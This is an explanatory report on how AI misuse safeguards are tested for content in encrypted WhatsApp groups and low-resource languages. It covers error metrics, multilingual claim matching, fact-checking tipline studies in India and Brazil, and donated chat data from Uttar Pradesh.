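# Evaluating AI misuse risks in closed messaging channels and low-resource languages

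## Encrypted groups, under-resourced languages and the measures used to test AI safeguards

AI misuse means using an AI system to harm or deceive other people, such as by cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. AI companies and the platforms that carry AI-generated content use safeguards to try to prevent misuse. Researchers test a safeguard by giving it examples and counting its mistakes. Most of the examples are typed sentences in a single language, usually English.

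Families, congregations and political parties keep WhatsApp groups where members send voice notes, forward pictures and switch languages mid-sentence. These groups are closed messaging channels, meaning private or invitation-only chats whose content outsiders cannot search. A safeguard that scores well on typed English may or may not work there. This is hard to test because encryption prevents researchers from reading the messages, and many of the languages have no test material.

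### Refusing, flagging and recognising

Misuse tests cover three separate jobs. The first, refusing harmful requests, is done by chatbots. Researchers send a chatbot harmful requests and report the harmful compliance rate, the share that it answers instead of refusing (papers often call this the attack or jailbreak success rate). A chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so a fair test also counts refusals of harmless requests.

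A moderation classifier decides whether content is harmful. It can be as simple as a list of banned words or as complex as a large language model. A guard model is a similar tool, a language model trained to judge whether a request to another AI model, or that model's answer, is unsafe. Developers now offer guard models for dozens of languages, with very uneven results.

Deepfake detectors estimate whether AI generated a recording, picture or video, not whether it is harmful. An AI-generated birthday greeting, for example, is harmless. A genuine photograph of a flood can start a panic if it is reposted with the wrong city in the caption, but a perfect detector would correctly classify it as real.

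Success at one job is weak evidence of success at another. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) distinguish what a model will generate from what a moderator will flag, but note that both depend on the model recognising harm in the language of the input. Encryption also affects these jobs differently. A chatbot's operator can normally process the request unencrypted, wherever the user later sends the answer, but a messaging company needs access to the message itself to run a classifier or detector.

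### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's with a key that never leaves that device, so no one else, including the company relaying the message, can read it. WhatsApp, which has more than 3 billion users, has applied this by default since 2016. A closed group is not always end-to-end encrypted, however. *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) points out that Telegram does not encrypt its channels end to end by default, so an invitation-only Telegram group can be closed to outsiders but readable by the company.

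WhatsApp encrypts text, voice, pictures and video, so its owner, Meta, cannot run a classifier over this content on its servers, and academics cannot draw a random sample of it. Much other information remains visible. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, lists who is talking to whom, when they sent their messages and how their social network is connected, which engineers call metadata. Alphonso and colleagues add account details and profile images, and note that WhatsApp can limit forwarding without reading messages.

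Users can also share content with companies by reporting it. When someone reports a sender or a group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages from that source, along with the sender's or group's ID, the time sent and the message type, according to its *How to block and report someone*. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* explains that a report on Facebook Messenger also forwards recent messages from an encrypted chat for review. Reports are an unrepresentative sample because they contain what someone in the chat objected to, so a false rumour that every member of a group believes may go unreported.

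A message is readable text on the phone before encryption and after decryption, so software on the phone can inspect it and any group member can show it to someone else. Green mentions that copies also get out through cloud backups, which are not always encrypted, and through chats with businesses. Some optional AI features also send text off the phone, to a processing system designed to keep it unreadable to Meta.

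Some people dispute WhatsApp's claim that it provides end-to-end encryption. The Texas attorney general sued Meta over the claim in May 2026, as Ars Technica reported in *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). Private plaintiffs had already brought similar suits. Meta denies the allegations, and its second motion to dismiss one of those suits was still pending in September 2026, according to Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026). Green found no solid evidence in the first complaint he examined, and argued that copying nearly every user's messages would almost certainly leave traces in the app's code, which outsiders can decompile. The outcome matters less for testing safeguards than it might seem, because independent researchers cannot access the messages whether or not Meta can read them.

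### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training and testing AI, even if many people speak it. Labelled data consists of examples that a person has marked with the right answer, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Unlabelled data is text or speech without these labels. A model can use it to learn how the language works, but not what its speakers consider a threat.

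*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known classification of languages by available data. It sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes using both labelled and unlabelled data, with labelled datasets counted in two large catalogues and Wikipedia pages as the measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
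|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
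| 5 | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of people who speak a language does not determine how well resourced it is. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the dataset catalogues, while Somali, with about 18 million, had 5,500 articles and 2 entries. The contrast is starker among Indian languages. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) give Hindi as an example of class 4 and Telugu, which has some 80 million native speakers, as an example of class 1.

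Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) reached a similar result in *ABAQUS*, a newer and much wider count. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, AI models, benchmarks (standard test sets), translated text, grammars and dictionaries. Nearly three-quarters, 73.6%, scored below 10. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their numbers of speakers would suggest, because institutions and volunteers built resources for them. Malay scores only 24, partly because researchers file most data from the wider Malay-speaking world under Indonesian. The most telling figure for safety testing is that only 210 of the 8,168 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks that Massoud and Ahmadi counted, so a developer can list a language as supported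 without anyone having a ready means of checking.

Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. In some papers it meant missing data, in others a lack of trained researchers or computing equipment, and in others a language's exclusion from schools and government. Quechua has millions of speakers and still counts as low-resource. Measures of a language's resources also leave out private chats, so a language used constantly on WhatsApp can still rank low if it has little text on Wikipedia.

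### Mixed, romanised and dialect text

Even a well-resourced language can reach a classifier in an unfamiliar form. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, as in "Llego tarde, save me a seat" ("I'm running late, save me a seat"). Romanised text is text in Latin letters for a language usually written in another script. A Hindi speaker may type "kal milte hain" ("see you tomorrow") instead of कल मिलते हैं. Romanised Hindi has no single agreed spelling, so one word can be spelled several ways. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary. In African American English, "she be working Saturdays" means that she regularly works on Saturdays.

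The three often overlap, but they cause different problems. For example, "kal ki meeting cancel ho gayi" ("tomorrow's meeting is cancelled") is both mixed and romanised. A word list in Hindi script matches nothing in romanised Hindi. The usual problem with dialect is false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. African American English is a variety of the best-resourced language in the world, so more data alone will not fix every error.

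### Counting the errors

If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless messages | 495 | 9,405 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90%. The *miss rate* is the remainder, 10%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A moderator reviewing the flagged messages would find more than five harmless ones for every harmful one, although both error rates seemed low. The cause is the low base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. Harmless messages are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of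 the harmful ones. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false-positive rate below 1%.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is useless here because a program that flagged nothing would score 99%, higher than the classifier's 95%.

*F1* combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, and in this example F1 is 0.26. If a laboratory tests the same classifier on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, a common design, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision rises to 95% and F1 to 0.92, even though the classifier has not improved. Two F1 scores are comparable only if the test sets contain similar shares of harmful items.

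Most classifiers give each item a score and flag those above a threshold their operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, so a false-positive rate means little without the miss rate. A keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues ran over romanised Hindi missed every piece of implicit hate in the test, though its false-positive rate of zero would suggest perfect fairness if reported alone.

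*AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. It does not depend on the threshold or on the share of harmful items. A classifier can have a good AUC in each of two languages and still work badly with a single threshold for both. If it scores every message in one language higher than similar messages in the other, that threshold will block more harmless messages in the first language and miss more harmful ones in the second.

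Studies of deepfake detectors usually report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. At an equal error rate of 10%, it misses one fake in ten and flags one genuine recording in ten. If 1% of the voice notes in a channel were fake, about 8% of the notes it flagged would be fake. Researchers also find that threshold after scoring the test set, whereas someone using a detector has to choose one beforehand.

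### What a score describes

Each of these numbers describes the population from which the test items came. Applying it to another population is a prediction, which can fail in two ways. First, the share of harmful items may differ, as in the F1 example. Anyone who knows the new share can correct for this with arithmetic, but nobody knows the share inside encrypted groups with any confidence. Second, the items themselves may differ. Recall and the false-positive rate then change too, by an amount that can only be measured with new test data. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on public English posts to keep its 90% recall on a forwarded picture with a caption in romanised Bengali.

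Translating an English test set is the cheap way to cover another language, but the translated prompts may differ from those its speakers would write. Sabadin and colleagues object that translated items test how a system handles translated text, "which is not how people speak", and ask for items that native speakers have written or checked.

The choice of harmless items matters just as much. Many good tests use contrast cases, which are harmless items that look like harmful ones. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. It may be a step in grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. If a classifier wrongly flags 40% of such cases, that figure measures how well it distinguishes messages that look alike but differ in meaning. The classifier would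 not flag 40% of the messages in a family group, because most of them don't resemble harmful ones.

Chance can also make languages appear to differ when a study compares many of them. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with 100 test items and a true error rate of 10%. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. Speakers of the language ranked last in a small test may therefore be no worse served than speakers of the others.

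Testing a safeguard on real messages from closed groups requires members to supply them. Members can forward suspicious items to a tipline, a messaging account that fact-checkers run, or take part in data donation, where they agree to share their own chats with researchers once identifying details are removed. Either way, the sample depends on who volunteers and what they choose to share.

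## What fact-checking tiplines show about encrypted groups

Tiplines can reveal messages from end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption, because a member of the chat forwards them. Fact-checkers set up tiplines to answer the public's questions, but the forwarded messages also form an archive of what people received in chats researchers could not enter.

### How a tipline works

A fact-checking organisation runs a tipline by advertising a WhatsApp number to which people can forward messages they doubt. Suppose someone forwards a warning that the local bank will close on Friday. Software compares it with everything the tipline has received. If it closely resembles earlier messages, the software groups it with them, and if a fact-checker has already dealt with that group, the sender gets the stored answer at once. Otherwise the message waits for a fact-checker. Fact-checkers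 can't look into everything, so they often start with the largest groups of messages, reasoning that a rumour many people forward is probably spreading widely. Once a fact-checker has written a verdict, the software sends it to the people who asked and to anyone who forwards a version of the rumour later.

Tiplines answer many requests with stored fact-checks. Clara Jiménez Cruz, who runs the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, told the journalism institute Poynter that a single employee used to handle 200 to 300 requests a day. During the COVID-19 pandemic the daily average rose to about 950, and some people could wait weeks for a reply. In July 2020 Maldita added a chatbot that matches each request to its published articles, and staff can step in when the bot picks the wrong one. *Kalabalık doğrularsa* (Ballısoy, 2026) describes how Cofacts, in Taiwan, relies on volunteers to check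 suspicious messages and answers them through a chatbot and an open database.

Good matching saves labour and affects what researchers can learn from the archive. If the software fails to recognise that 50 messages are rewordings of one rumour, that rumour looks like 50 rare ones.

### Recognising one claim in several languages

The software's task is claim matching, which Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, define as finding pairs of messages that a single fact-check could answer. Messages with similar wording may still need separate fact-checks. For example, two warnings about a fake picture in their data use almost the same words, but one names the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the other names the cricketer Virat Kohli.

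The matching system uses a language model to turn each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. It then computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two messages match if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

Good embedding models existed for English, but the family of models that Kazemi and colleagues wanted to use did not cover Bengali, Malayalam or Tamil. They transferred the quality of an English model, the teacher, to a student model that had already seen text in 100 languages. The training data consisted of English sentences paired with translations. For an English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, training reduces

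(teacher(*s*) − student(*s*))² + (teacher(*s*) − student(*t*))²

averaged over many pairs. The first term keeps the student's English embeddings close to the teacher's. The second pulls the embedding of the translation towards the same place. After enough pairs, a Tamil sentence lands near its English equivalent, and two Tamil sentences with similar meanings land near each other. Nobody has to label matching claims in Tamil to train the model, although someone must have translated enough text.

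Testing it did require labels, so native speakers judged 2,343 pairs of messages from WhatsApp and published fact-checks. These are the student model's best F1 scores, with the threshold that produced each.

| Language | Labelled pairs | Share that match | F1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 398 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 399 | 21% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 604 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
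| Bengali | 644 | 6% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tamil | 298 | 11% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| All five | 2,343 | 11% | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The student model beat two existing multilingual models in every language. In Tamil, those two scored only 0.26 and 0.50. The ranking of the languages is less certain than it looks, because the share of matching pairs differs between languages and the Tamil test contained only about 33 matches. Scores in Bengali and Malayalam varied by about 0.2 between test splits, so the order of those two could be due to chance. The gap between English and Tamil is less likely to be due to chance.

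The last column matters more for anyone reading tipline statistics, because counts of "distinct rumours" in two languages are not comparable if both use the same threshold. A threshold of 0.90 is too strict for English, where it splits rewordings of one claim, and too loose for Tamil, where it merges different claims. Of the 89 errors Kazemi and colleagues inspected, 65 were missed matches. Most of the 24 false matches were pairs that shared some claims but not others, as long forwarded messages often do. The version they gave to more than 12 fact-checking organisations grouped messages automatically only above 0.95, and a person had to confirm weaker matches.

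The model can also match messages across languages, so a fact-check in Hindi could answer a question in Malayalam. Kazemi and colleagues tested this by grouping 37,823 messages from an Indian tipline, and a journalist examined the 559 groups with at least five different messages. The journalist's examples were in more than one language in 137 of these groups, and the journalist found the same claim across languages in 132 of the 137. This precision is good, but the trial could not measure how many cross-language matches the software had missed.

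Embedding models have improved since 2021, but some of the difficulty comes from the messages themselves. In *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024) found that capital letters, punctuation and missing accents all disrupted matching in Portuguese, a well-resourced language. Matching long WhatsApp texts to short tweets worked so badly that they had to add keyword filters and check the results by hand. Rakesh Dubbudu founded the Indian fact-checking group Factly and runs a tipline used heavily for Telugu. In Meedan's interview *Catching viral misinformation early*, he asked for better matching in regional languages. Meedan is the non-profit that makes Check, the tipline software he uses.

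### The 2019 Indian election tipline

The main evidence that tips reflect what circulates comes from India's 2019 general election. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, studied Checkpoint, a tipline that the Indian media company PROTO ran with technical help from WhatsApp. Checkpoint received 157,995 messages between March and June 2019. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

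They compared these with 668,829 texts and 1.3 million images from the same months, taken from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics that anyone could join through a shared link. They also compared them with 1.2 million images from ShareChat, an Indian social network, and with 5,444 fact-checks in English and Hindi and the tweets those fact-checks addressed.

For text, the researchers used the 2021 embedding model with a threshold of 0.90 throughout. For images, they used PDQ, which reduces an image to a short string of bits. Resizing or re-saving an image changes few of these bits, so the researchers treated two images as the same if fewer than 31 bits differed.

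| Measure | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar tips that also appeared in public groups | 25% of 23,597 | 93% of 257 |
| Items shared over 100 times in public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Public-group shares made after the first tip, for items in both | 38.9% | 32% |

Text appears to overlap far more than images in the first row, but much of the gap probably comes from how the samples were chosen. The image figure covers every image that anyone sent. The text figure covers only messages that had at least five different versions and that a journalist judged checkable, so it leaves out rumours that only one person forwarded.

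The second row is the strongest result. Items that appeared more often in the public groups were more likely to reach the tipline, even though the tipline received only about a tenth as many messages as the groups. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular text claims (10%), compared with the tipline's 23%. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers took most of their leads from open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter. The study's collection of fact-checks contained only English and Hindi, which may also have lowered the figure. The strict threshold for English probably caused some text matches to be missed too, so 23% may be an underestimate. Only about 10% of links shared over 1,000 times reached the tipline as exact copies, partly because shortened addresses made them hard to match.

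About half of the matching images appeared in a public group before anyone sent them to the tipline, but among the tenth of images with the most shares, about 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues infer that these popular images had already been circulating between individuals or in small private groups. That is plausible, since the people who sent the tips must have seen the images somewhere, but the images could also have been circulating in public groups outside the 5,000 or on another platform.

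The third row of the table is more worrying for fact-checkers, because it shows that most public-group shares of these items happened before the first tip. This is compatible with the 80% figure only if the images that appeared in the public groups first accounted for a large part of all shares. Fact-checkers also still have to check the item after a tip arrives. In the text groups with checkable claims, half of all submissions arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours, or a little over five days. A fact-check that takes three days would reach many of the people who asked only after they had lost interest.

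Pictures of newspapers and other images with text made up over 40% of the image tips, and memes about 35%. The three most common images all carried false claims, including an old government circular that people passed off as a leaked warning of a terrorist plot. The most common text claim was that voters missing from the electoral roll should demand a "challenge vote". It arrived 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. Of the 559 large groups of messages that the journalist read, 114 were advertising or spam and 177 were about the tipline itself, such as reminders from people still waiting for an answer.

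### English, Hindi and Telugu tips in 2021

In 2021 several Indian states held elections during the country's worst wave of COVID-19, and six fact-checking organisations ran tiplines together as the Ekta consortium. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) started with 950 text claims that these organisations had processed between March and May. They kept only languages with more than 100 claims, which left 580 claims from 451 users in English, Hindi and Telugu.

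| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 271 | 199 | 110 |
| Users | 237 | 173 | 61 |
| About COVID-19 | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| About elections or politics | 13% | 34% | 37% |
| False or partly false | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| True | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| No clear verdict | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Average days to an answer | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 |

English speakers asked about the pandemic more than three times as often as about politics, while Telugu speakers asked about both equally often. A test set made only of English tips would therefore have under-represented political rumours. Telugu speakers also waited about a day longer for an answer. Shahi and Hale note that most Telugu claims were inconclusive. The same was true of English and Hindi claims, and Hindi had the largest inconclusive share. Many of these tips were impossible to check. For example, one person asked about a bank refusing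 coins but named neither the bank nor the place.

The Telugu column covers only 61 people, who sent nearly two claims each on average. Differences in verdicts could also reflect the habits of particular fact-checkers, who used 12 labels that had to be merged into four. Under their agreement with the consortium, Shahi and Hale couldn't identify any organisation, so readers can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the fact-checker.

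The elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, where most people speak Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali, but the study includes none of these languages because too few claims in them had been fact-checked. Rumours surely circulated in these languages, but Shahi and Hale found that very few tips in such regional languages were debunked, which they attribute partly to a shortage of fact-checkers who speak them. Users may also not know that they can send tips in these languages. A low-resource language can therefore be missing from a tipline archive for much the same reasons it is missing from a labelled dataset.

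### From tips to circulation

A message reaches a tipline only if someone who receives it knows that the tipline exists, doubts the message and takes the trouble to send it. Suppose each recipient has the same small chance, *p*, of doing all this. If *n* people see the message and act independently, the chance that at least one of them sends it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a thousand, a message that 100 people see has about a 10% chance of reaching the tipline. With 1,000 viewers the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 the message is almost certain to arrive. This alone would make coverage rise with popularity, as Kazemi and colleagues found in 2019. In a community whose members are a tenth as likely to send tips, a message with 1,000 viewers has only about a 10% chance of reaching the tipline. A claim missing from the archive may therefore be rare, or it may be common among people who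 don't use tiplines.

Awareness of tiplines varies widely. PROTO advertised Checkpoint most heavily in Hindi and English, which made up 82% of the messages with checkable claims. Malayalam accounted for 6%, and Marathi, Telugu and Tamil for roughly 2% each. These shares reflect the advertising as well as the languages people use. Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues' *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%* (2024) points out that many social media users in rural India are new to online information. Phone access also affects who can use a tipline. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Rural Fact Checkers for Community Narrative Report* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 25% of women in rural India owned a smartphone, compared with 41% of men. Women who had a phone often needed a male relative's permission to use it.

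Tiplines depend on people to forward messages they doubt. As with reports to WhatsApp, a false story that everyone in a group believes produces no tips, and neither does a private threat that the recipient would rather not show to strangers. Harmless chat, such as birthday greetings, is also missing because nobody asks fact-checkers about it. The share of false items among tips therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of false items in the chats.

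Some tipline users send far more than others. Hale and colleagues examined 49,422 submissions to three Brazilian tiplines during the 2022 election. More than half of the users sent a single item, while 5% of users supplied 41% of the distinct items, and one person sent 299. Dubbudu has also seen frequent senders at Factly, where many users forward any claim they receive. Frequent senders are useful because they submit claims that a more selective person would have ignored, but they also give a few people's chats a lot of weight.

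The people who organise a tipline also influence what it receives. Jency Jacob, the managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site Boom, told Poynter in 2019 that journalists were "trolling" Checkpoint with queries after learning that it was a research project and did not promise everyone an answer. In Brazil, Hale and colleagues compared the three tiplines with the national election authority's chatbot, whose users could also submit claims to the same fact-checkers. Texts to the tiplines averaged 637 characters, and many were long forwarded messages. Texts to the chatbot averaged 35 characters and read like search queries. The largest group of chatbot texts, with 7,211 messages, contained variations on an example the chatbot had offered. Only 18% of videos and 1% of images appeared in both the tiplines and the chatbot.

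Separate tiplines also reach separate audiences. Among Brazilian users who sent at least two messages, 93% used only one of the three tiplines. In India, Shahi and Hale found no user whose fact-checked claims had gone to more than one organisation. In Brazil, the amount of new text grew at a nearly constant rate as more users were counted, which suggests that the tiplines were far from collecting everything that circulated. Some of the text counted as new may have been rewordings that the matching software failed to recognise.

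The 2019 comparison with public groups cannot show how well tips cover private ones. Just over one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public political group, so the comparison left out most people's chats entirely. People may also behave differently in a group that strangers can join than in one with relatives. The overlap could also overstate the tipline's coverage, since PROTO asked for election rumours and the public groups existed to discuss politics. Three-quarters of the image clusters in the tips had no match in the public groups. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that tips capture private circulation, and some of those images probably did come from private chats. However, the researchers received only anonymous sender codes and timestamps, so they could not check where any particular image had circulated.

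During an election, a well-advertised tipline will probably receive many of the images that spread most widely in public political groups. This is the best-supported conclusion, and there is much less evidence for quiet periods, languages with few speakers, or content shared only within families.

### Tips as test material

A biased sample can still be a good source of test items. Someone testing a moderation classifier or a deepfake detector needs difficult examples that real people received, and an archive of tips has plenty. The examples keep their original language and spelling, and the form in which the app delivered them, such as a photograph of a newspaper page or a video that has passed through several phones. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit collects suspected AI-made media through a WhatsApp helpline, announced in Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

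The archive also contains versions of the same claim written by speakers of different languages. In the 2019 data, 54 of the 257 groups with checkable claims included between two and six languages. A tester could use such groups to check, without translating anything, whether a classifier treats the Malayalam and English versions of a rumour alike. Shahi and Hale's data also contained 58 tips that turned out to be true. Each was suspicious enough that someone asked about it, which makes these tips useful contrast cases for a model meant to recognise falsehoods.

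Messages sent to a tipline can retain some of their forwarding history. WhatsApp labels a message "forwarded many times" when it is at least five forwards away from its original sender, and Maldita could see this label on the requests its chatbot received. Maldita analysed more than 8,000 requests from one month in 2021 and found that messages with the label were three times as likely to contain misinformation as the others. The label doesn't show the path a message took or how many people saw it, but a tester can use it to check whether a safeguard works on messages with the longest forwarding chains.

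Researchers can easily lose features of the original messages when they prepare data for other purposes. Shahi and Hale removed emojis, numbers and links, merged romanised Hindi with Hindi in its own script, and translated everything into English to compare topics. That suited their research questions, but a safeguard would have to handle the original messages. The translation software also turned a romanised Hindi question about a lockdown in Maharashtra into "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?", an error they corrected by hand. Voice notes are the largest gap. The 2019 study covered text, images and links, Shahi and Hale used only text, and audio made up less than 3% of submissions to the Brazilian tiplines.

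Fact-checkers judge only whether a claim is true, so testers would need native speakers of each language to add labels for harm and AI generation. Annotators in the 2021 study disagreed even on the simpler question of whether a message contained a checkable claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.30 in Bengali and about 0.6 in the other four languages.

Privacy limits what a tipline can share. The person who forwards a message agrees to its use, but its writer may not know it is being used. Before releasing their 2021 dataset, Kazemi and colleagues removed phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses and number plates. In its *Cryptochat* project, Meedan tested a legal and ethical framework for collecting tips with users' consent.

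The supply of new tips depends on organisations that are short of money. Huang and Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom* that Meta was reducing its payments to news organisations that check WhatsApp messages. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% of fact-checking organisations said their revenue fell in 2025, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. If a regional tipline closes, testers lose fresh examples in a language that may have few other sources.

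Researchers can use tips to measure how often a safeguard misses harmful items of the kinds people report, and how often it wrongly flags true items that look suspicious. To measure how often it would flag ordinary conversation, which people rarely send to fact-checkers, researchers need group members to share whole stretches of their chats.

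## Donated WhatsApp messages and how well AI models label them

Data donation can supply the ordinary conversation that tiplines lack, because donors share whole group chats, including greetings, price lists and school notices as well as rumours. Local people can then label the messages, and researchers can count how often an AI model gives the same labels.

### How a donation works

The main Indian studies used a tool that Garimella and Chauchard (2024) describe in *WhatsApp Explorer*. A research associate visits a potential donor, explains the project and leaves a flyer with a hotline number and instructions for withdrawing. Anyone who agrees scans a code with WhatsApp's "linked devices" function, which normally connects the app to a computer. The associate's tablet then lists the donor's groups with the eligible ones ticked, and the donor can untick any of them. In the Indian and Brazilian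 pilots, a group was eligible if it had more than four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. The tool copies the last two months of messages, plus the next two months if the donor agrees, and then disconnects. The associate never sees the messages. Donors receive a small reward, typically phone credit.

Before the team stores any text, Google software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with random codes, and the team later deletes the key that could reverse them. Another program blurs faces and number plates in images and videos. The team leaves an item unblurred only if it appeared in at least five donated groups and a researcher has checked that it contains nothing personal. Staff then check the data for personal details the software missed.

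Few people agree to donate. In August 2023, Garimella and Chauchard approached randomly chosen residents of one district in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and the share who donated never passed 15%. More than half of those contacted could not have donated, because they had no smartphone, no mobile data at that moment or too little activity on WhatsApp. Some groups, such as young men, donated at almost three times the overall rate. The researchers then hired 35 local people to each recruit about ten donors nearby, with quotas to keep the donors varied. This brought in 379 donors and 1,094 WhatsApp groups at a fraction of the cost, but nobody recorded how many people refused.

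These donors belonged to an average of 14.6 groups each. An average of 2.9 met the rules on size and activity, and donors shared 2.5 of those, so the rules excluded far more groups than the donors did. Donors also had about 140 one-to-one conversations each, which the tool never copies. A scammer who clones someone's voice to ask a relative for money would probably do so in a one-to-one conversation.

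### Group members who did not consent

Garimella and Chauchard call the donor a "gateway user" because one person's consent gives researchers access to other people's messages in a group. The groups in their Indian pilot had 195 members on average. A later collection from Uttar Pradesh contained 4,818 groups from 3,127 donors. If those groups were similar in size, they had about 940,000 members in total, counting people once for each group they belonged to.

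Garimella and Chauchard consider it impractical, and sometimes bad for the research, to ask every group member for consent. Instead, they try to make members other than the donor unidentifiable, and they avoid small groups because these are more likely to be intimate. They designed the protocol around the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and argue that it preserves the other members' right to privacy. They concede that no anonymisation is perfect and rely on the GDPR's provision for work in the public interest to cover the remaining risk.

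Anonymisation limits the damage if data leaks, but it does not give the other members a choice about whether their messages are shared. When a donor shares future messages, the rest of the group may write for two months without knowing that their messages are being copied. Donors may not fully understand the arrangement either. Garimella (2025) notes in *Data Donation on Social Media* that many people who donate data are unaware of how researchers collect, store or reuse it.

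Stricter methods leave less material for testing a safeguard. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that Katharina Knop-Hülß, who studied the chats of groups such as choirs and sports clubs, showed participants a log with the names replaced before they decided whether to opt in. She could not share the data outside her team, so nobody else could use it as a test set. A tool called Dona keeps only user codes, timestamps and the number of words in each message, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets*. This protects the other people in the chat but leaves no content to label. *Synopsis* (2025) proposes inferring trends from encrypted representations of messages, which would show researchers what is circulating without showing them the text.

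### 5.5 million messages from Uttar Pradesh

Nemani and Garimella (2026) analysed that later collection in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. A survey team visited 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh, a state of more than 220 million people. The researchers chose the locations to approximate the state's mix of ages, religions and castes. The collection contains more than 5.5 million messages from April to September 2024, a period that included India's general election. Only about 10% of the groups were explicitly political. The others included family, work, religious and village-council groups.

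About 1% of the messages (55,936) carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, and Nemani and Garimella call these viral. They kept every viral message and a random 5% of the rest, for a total of 273,913 texts, images and videos. Sampling this way should produce about 328,000 messages, and they don't explain the difference. Voice notes and stickers may account for part of it, since the analysed set contains neither.

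Images and videos made up 56.3% of the analysed set. Their share in everyday chats is probably a little lower, because viral messages, which are mostly images and videos, make up about a fifth of this set. It cannot be much lower, because even if every viral message were an image or a video, 45% of the others would be too. In the Indian pilot, which counted all messages, the share was 53%.

Political content was even more visual, with about 65% of it in images or videos. A moderation classifier that reads only typed messages would miss most of it. AI models assigned these topics after describing each image and video in writing, so errors in either step could affect the 65% figure.

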